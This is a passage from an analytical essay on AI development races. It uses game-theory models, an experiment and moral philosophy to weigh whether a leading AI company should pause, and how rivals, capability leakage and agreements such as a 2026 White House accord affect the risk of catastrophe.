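In the first case, the two best teams push each other to take risks, and the runner-up can be more careful once its close rival quits. In the second, the leader has room to take some care, but the two teams that remain after it quits do not. A company with a long lead should therefore be more reluctant to quit than a company in a close race. In late 2026, Google was so close behind Anthropic and OpenAI that if either had quit, the other would still not have had a comfortable lead.

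Quitting is different from using a lead to be careful. Carlsmith, the Anthropic employee who argued that safety research needs time, calls quitting "dropping out of the race" and using a lead this way "burning a lead".

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows that a careful company can also lose even if everyone would be better off being careful. Two companies race for a large prize. Ignoring safety makes a company, for example, 1.5 times as fast, but may cause a setback in which it loses everything. Both companies would do better if both were careful than if both ignored safety, provided the risk of a setback is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5).

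Each company may still prefer to be careless. A careful company gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, which averages a quarter if both kinds of rival are equally common. A careless company gets the whole prize or half of it, which averages three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast if it avoids a setback. Carelessness is therefore the better choice for each company until the risk of a setback reaches 78% (1 − 1/(3 × 1.5)). When the risk is between 33% and 78%, companies that copy whatever has worked best for others end up careless, and all of them are worse off than if they had all been careful.

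Han and colleagues added companies to their model that start out careful, then copy their rival's last move, but this did not change the result in a short race. Careful companies do much better in a long race, where most of the income is earned during the race. If powerful AI is near, the model is a serious argument against relying on one company's good example.

A pause may also change how a rival behaves once it catches up. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so letting it catch up adds to the danger. A bitter enemy close behind is more willing to take that risk while it trails, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

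### When one slowdown leads to another

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. A company's profit rises as its own system improves and falls as its rival's does, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. What two level companies do depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

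| Danger of racing | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Both race |
| Between the two limits | Either both race or both keep pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Both keep pace with safety research |

If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so makes restraint easier to sustain.

Between the limits, the result depends on what the companies expect of each other. If the leader slows down, its rival continues at full speed, and both keep to the pace of safety research only once the rival has caught up. Until then, the rival behaves exactly as it would if it meant to race forever, so a leader that resumed because its rival had not yet reacted, as Irving's conditional pause allows, might give up too early. If the rival keeps racing even after it catches up, the leader has lost its lead in return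 for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, that failed attempt costs the leader only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

The three companies in Gan's scenario also react to one another. When one almost stops, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, which lowers the risk from about 61% to 57%. Leakage is negative but modest. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would reduce the risk to 6%, and one company acting alone achieves only 27% of that improvement.

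The rivals could also respond by slowing down. When one of three companies falls back, each of the others has a better chance of winning and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each rival's chance of winning also moves from a third towards a half, where a little extra speed changes the odds most, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that the rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company keeps even if it loses, where *N* is the number of companies. With two companies, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times what a losing company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up and cancel some of the delay.

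Rivals may also slow down because they have less to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A year-long pause then delays the frontier by a full year, and half of that delay is negative leakage. Gan derived the 81% from assumed figures for the lead and the catch-up time, so real followers may depend on the leader much less.

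There is little evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people compete in pairs, choosing in each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that could cost them their winnings. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, which suggests that restraint can spread. They were also more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind, which suggests that a leader who gives up first place may later become more reckless. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding no support for their original hypotheses, that the level of risk and people's attitudes to risk mattered.

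*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Whether the opponents would stop if that country stopped depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. If the competitor is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting is better as long as the country values the shared outcome more than 56% as much as victory (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

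A government that put the risk at 5% if it rushed and 1% if nobody did would rush unless it valued the shared outcome at least 96% as much as victory. Carlsmith accepts that a competitor who does not believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do. Convincing rivals that the risk is real may therefore matter as much as setting an example.

### What would make the world less safe?

Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused. Capability leakage below 100% is not enough to make the world less safe, because the capability still arrives later than it would have without the pause.

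Suppose Company A would reach a dangerous capability in month 12, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each month of delay lowers that risk by one percentage point because safety research continues. Company A pauses for a year, and Company B would reach the capability in month 18 if it kept to its plans. The table shows the risk when Company B reaches it.

| Capability leakage | B is as careful as A | B adds 5 points of risk |
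|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 7% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% | 15% |
| 133% (backfire) | 12% | 17% |

If B is as careful as A, the pause makes the world less safe only if it backfires. If B adds five points of risk, the pause does harm once leakage exceeds about 17%. In general, a pause makes the world safer if

(1 − leakage rate) × delay without leakage × fall in risk per month > extra risk from having B in the lead

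A short lead makes this condition hard to meet. If B is only one month behind, the delay lowers the risk by at most one point, so a pause does harm even if B is only slightly more dangerous than A. Anthropic's argument is therefore most convincing when the race is close and the rivals' safeguards are clearly worse, and it does not depend on leakage.

A leader's restraint can also raise the world's total risk of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests two rules for a leading country whose rival keeps racing. One limits the risk the leader may take each month, and the other makes it do its research with older models. Both rules lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that somebody does. They slow the leader mostly in the last and most dangerous stage, when the rival can catch up. Alexander's plan to save a lead for the last moment carries a similar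 danger if the leader misjudges how close its rival is.

### What the moral arguments would require of a company

Sinnott-Armstrong's defence of the Sunday driver fails for a leading developer because the company's contribution is not small. In Gan's scenario, one company's decision changes the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Even if the true figure were a thousandth of that, the decision would change the expected number of deaths by about 1.4 million, assuming the catastrophe killed everyone.

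A company has a better excuse for not holding back if a rival would soon build the same system anyway. If the rival is one month behind, the company is like Tom, who adds his garden waste to a lake that will drown Robinson whether or not he does. But Barry and Øverland argue that Tom's reason to hold back is stronger the more likely his waste is to be part of what kills Robinson. That chance matters little for emissions, but an AI catastrophe might come from one identifiable system, and there is a high chance that the leading company would have built it.

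They let Tom profit from his load if he shares the proceeds with Robinson's relatives, but after a large enough AI catastrophe there might be nobody left to compensate. They also let him add the load to save another life, which is closer to Anthropic's claim that it stays at the frontier to make AI safer for everyone. That defence depends on whether the company reduces the risk from others by more than it adds.

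Murphy's limit on sacrifice would limit how long A pauses. Suppose that a year-long pause by everyone would cost A $10 billion, and that pausing alone costs it $2 billion a month because customers leave. A reaches the limit after five months. If A is six months ahead, the pause is still useful because it delays the capability by five months. If A is level with a rival, the pause may delay nothing. Since Murphy requires people to do as much good as they can within the limit, A should then spend the money on safety research or on reaching an agreement instead.

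But Murphy's limit applies to duties to help. A company whose own system endangers people also has a duty not to harm them, which is arguably stricter, and lost profit is a weaker excuse for breaching that duty than for failing to help.

A company that has already paused cannot take up the slack by pausing more, so it would have to make its rivals' systems safer, for example by publishing safety methods or paying for inspections that nobody else will fund. If Karnein is right about emissions, this could be a duty even though it is unfair to the company.

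On Johnson's view, AI companies should seek an agreement that binds them all. But his argument against a duty to cut back unilaterally doesn't apply to users of a shared resource who are large enough to do serious damage by themselves, so a leading developer may have a duty both to restrain itself and to seek an agreement.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another and if they all gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot by failing to. It also helps if a company loses little when others do not return its cooperation and would gain little by exploiting theirs. A company can influence several of these conditions by letting outsiders inspect its work, proposing a pause in short stages so that nobody risks much at once, and supporting penalties for companies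 that cheat.

Penalties can work even if joining an agreement is voluntary. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) extended the earlier race model so that companies could promise each other to be careful and be punished if they broke the promise. In the model, this made development safer under the conditions where carelessness would otherwise have spread, and companies that had promised nothing remained free to take risks.

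An agreement that leaves out speed would not fully meet Johnson's duty. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, companies that do more safety research also race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If each uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%.

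### The best case for each side

The case for carrying on is strongest for a company that has almost no lead over a much less careful rival, particularly one that does not believe in the danger. Such a rival would not follow the company's example, and if the company paused, the rival would have the most capable system within a few weeks. By continuing, the company can study the newest models and develop safety methods that others would not have produced. The weak point is that the company has to judge its own carefulness. Several companies may each believe they are the most careful, and at most one of them is right. Even that company has no reason to oppose a rule that would also slow its rivals.

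The case for restraint is strongest for a company that is several months ahead. It can pause for part of that time without being overtaken, so it need not worry about replacement or about a worse company taking the lead. Safety researchers gain time with models that are already powerful, while a rival has less to copy and perhaps less reason to hurry. If the rival speeds up instead, the company can resume before it loses its lead.

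A company without a lead can still argue for stopping if each additional racing company adds to the danger, as in Gan's scenario, or if its pause would persuade others to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. If the danger depends mainly on the most capable system, the effect of a pause by either company depended largely on whether the other would have followed.
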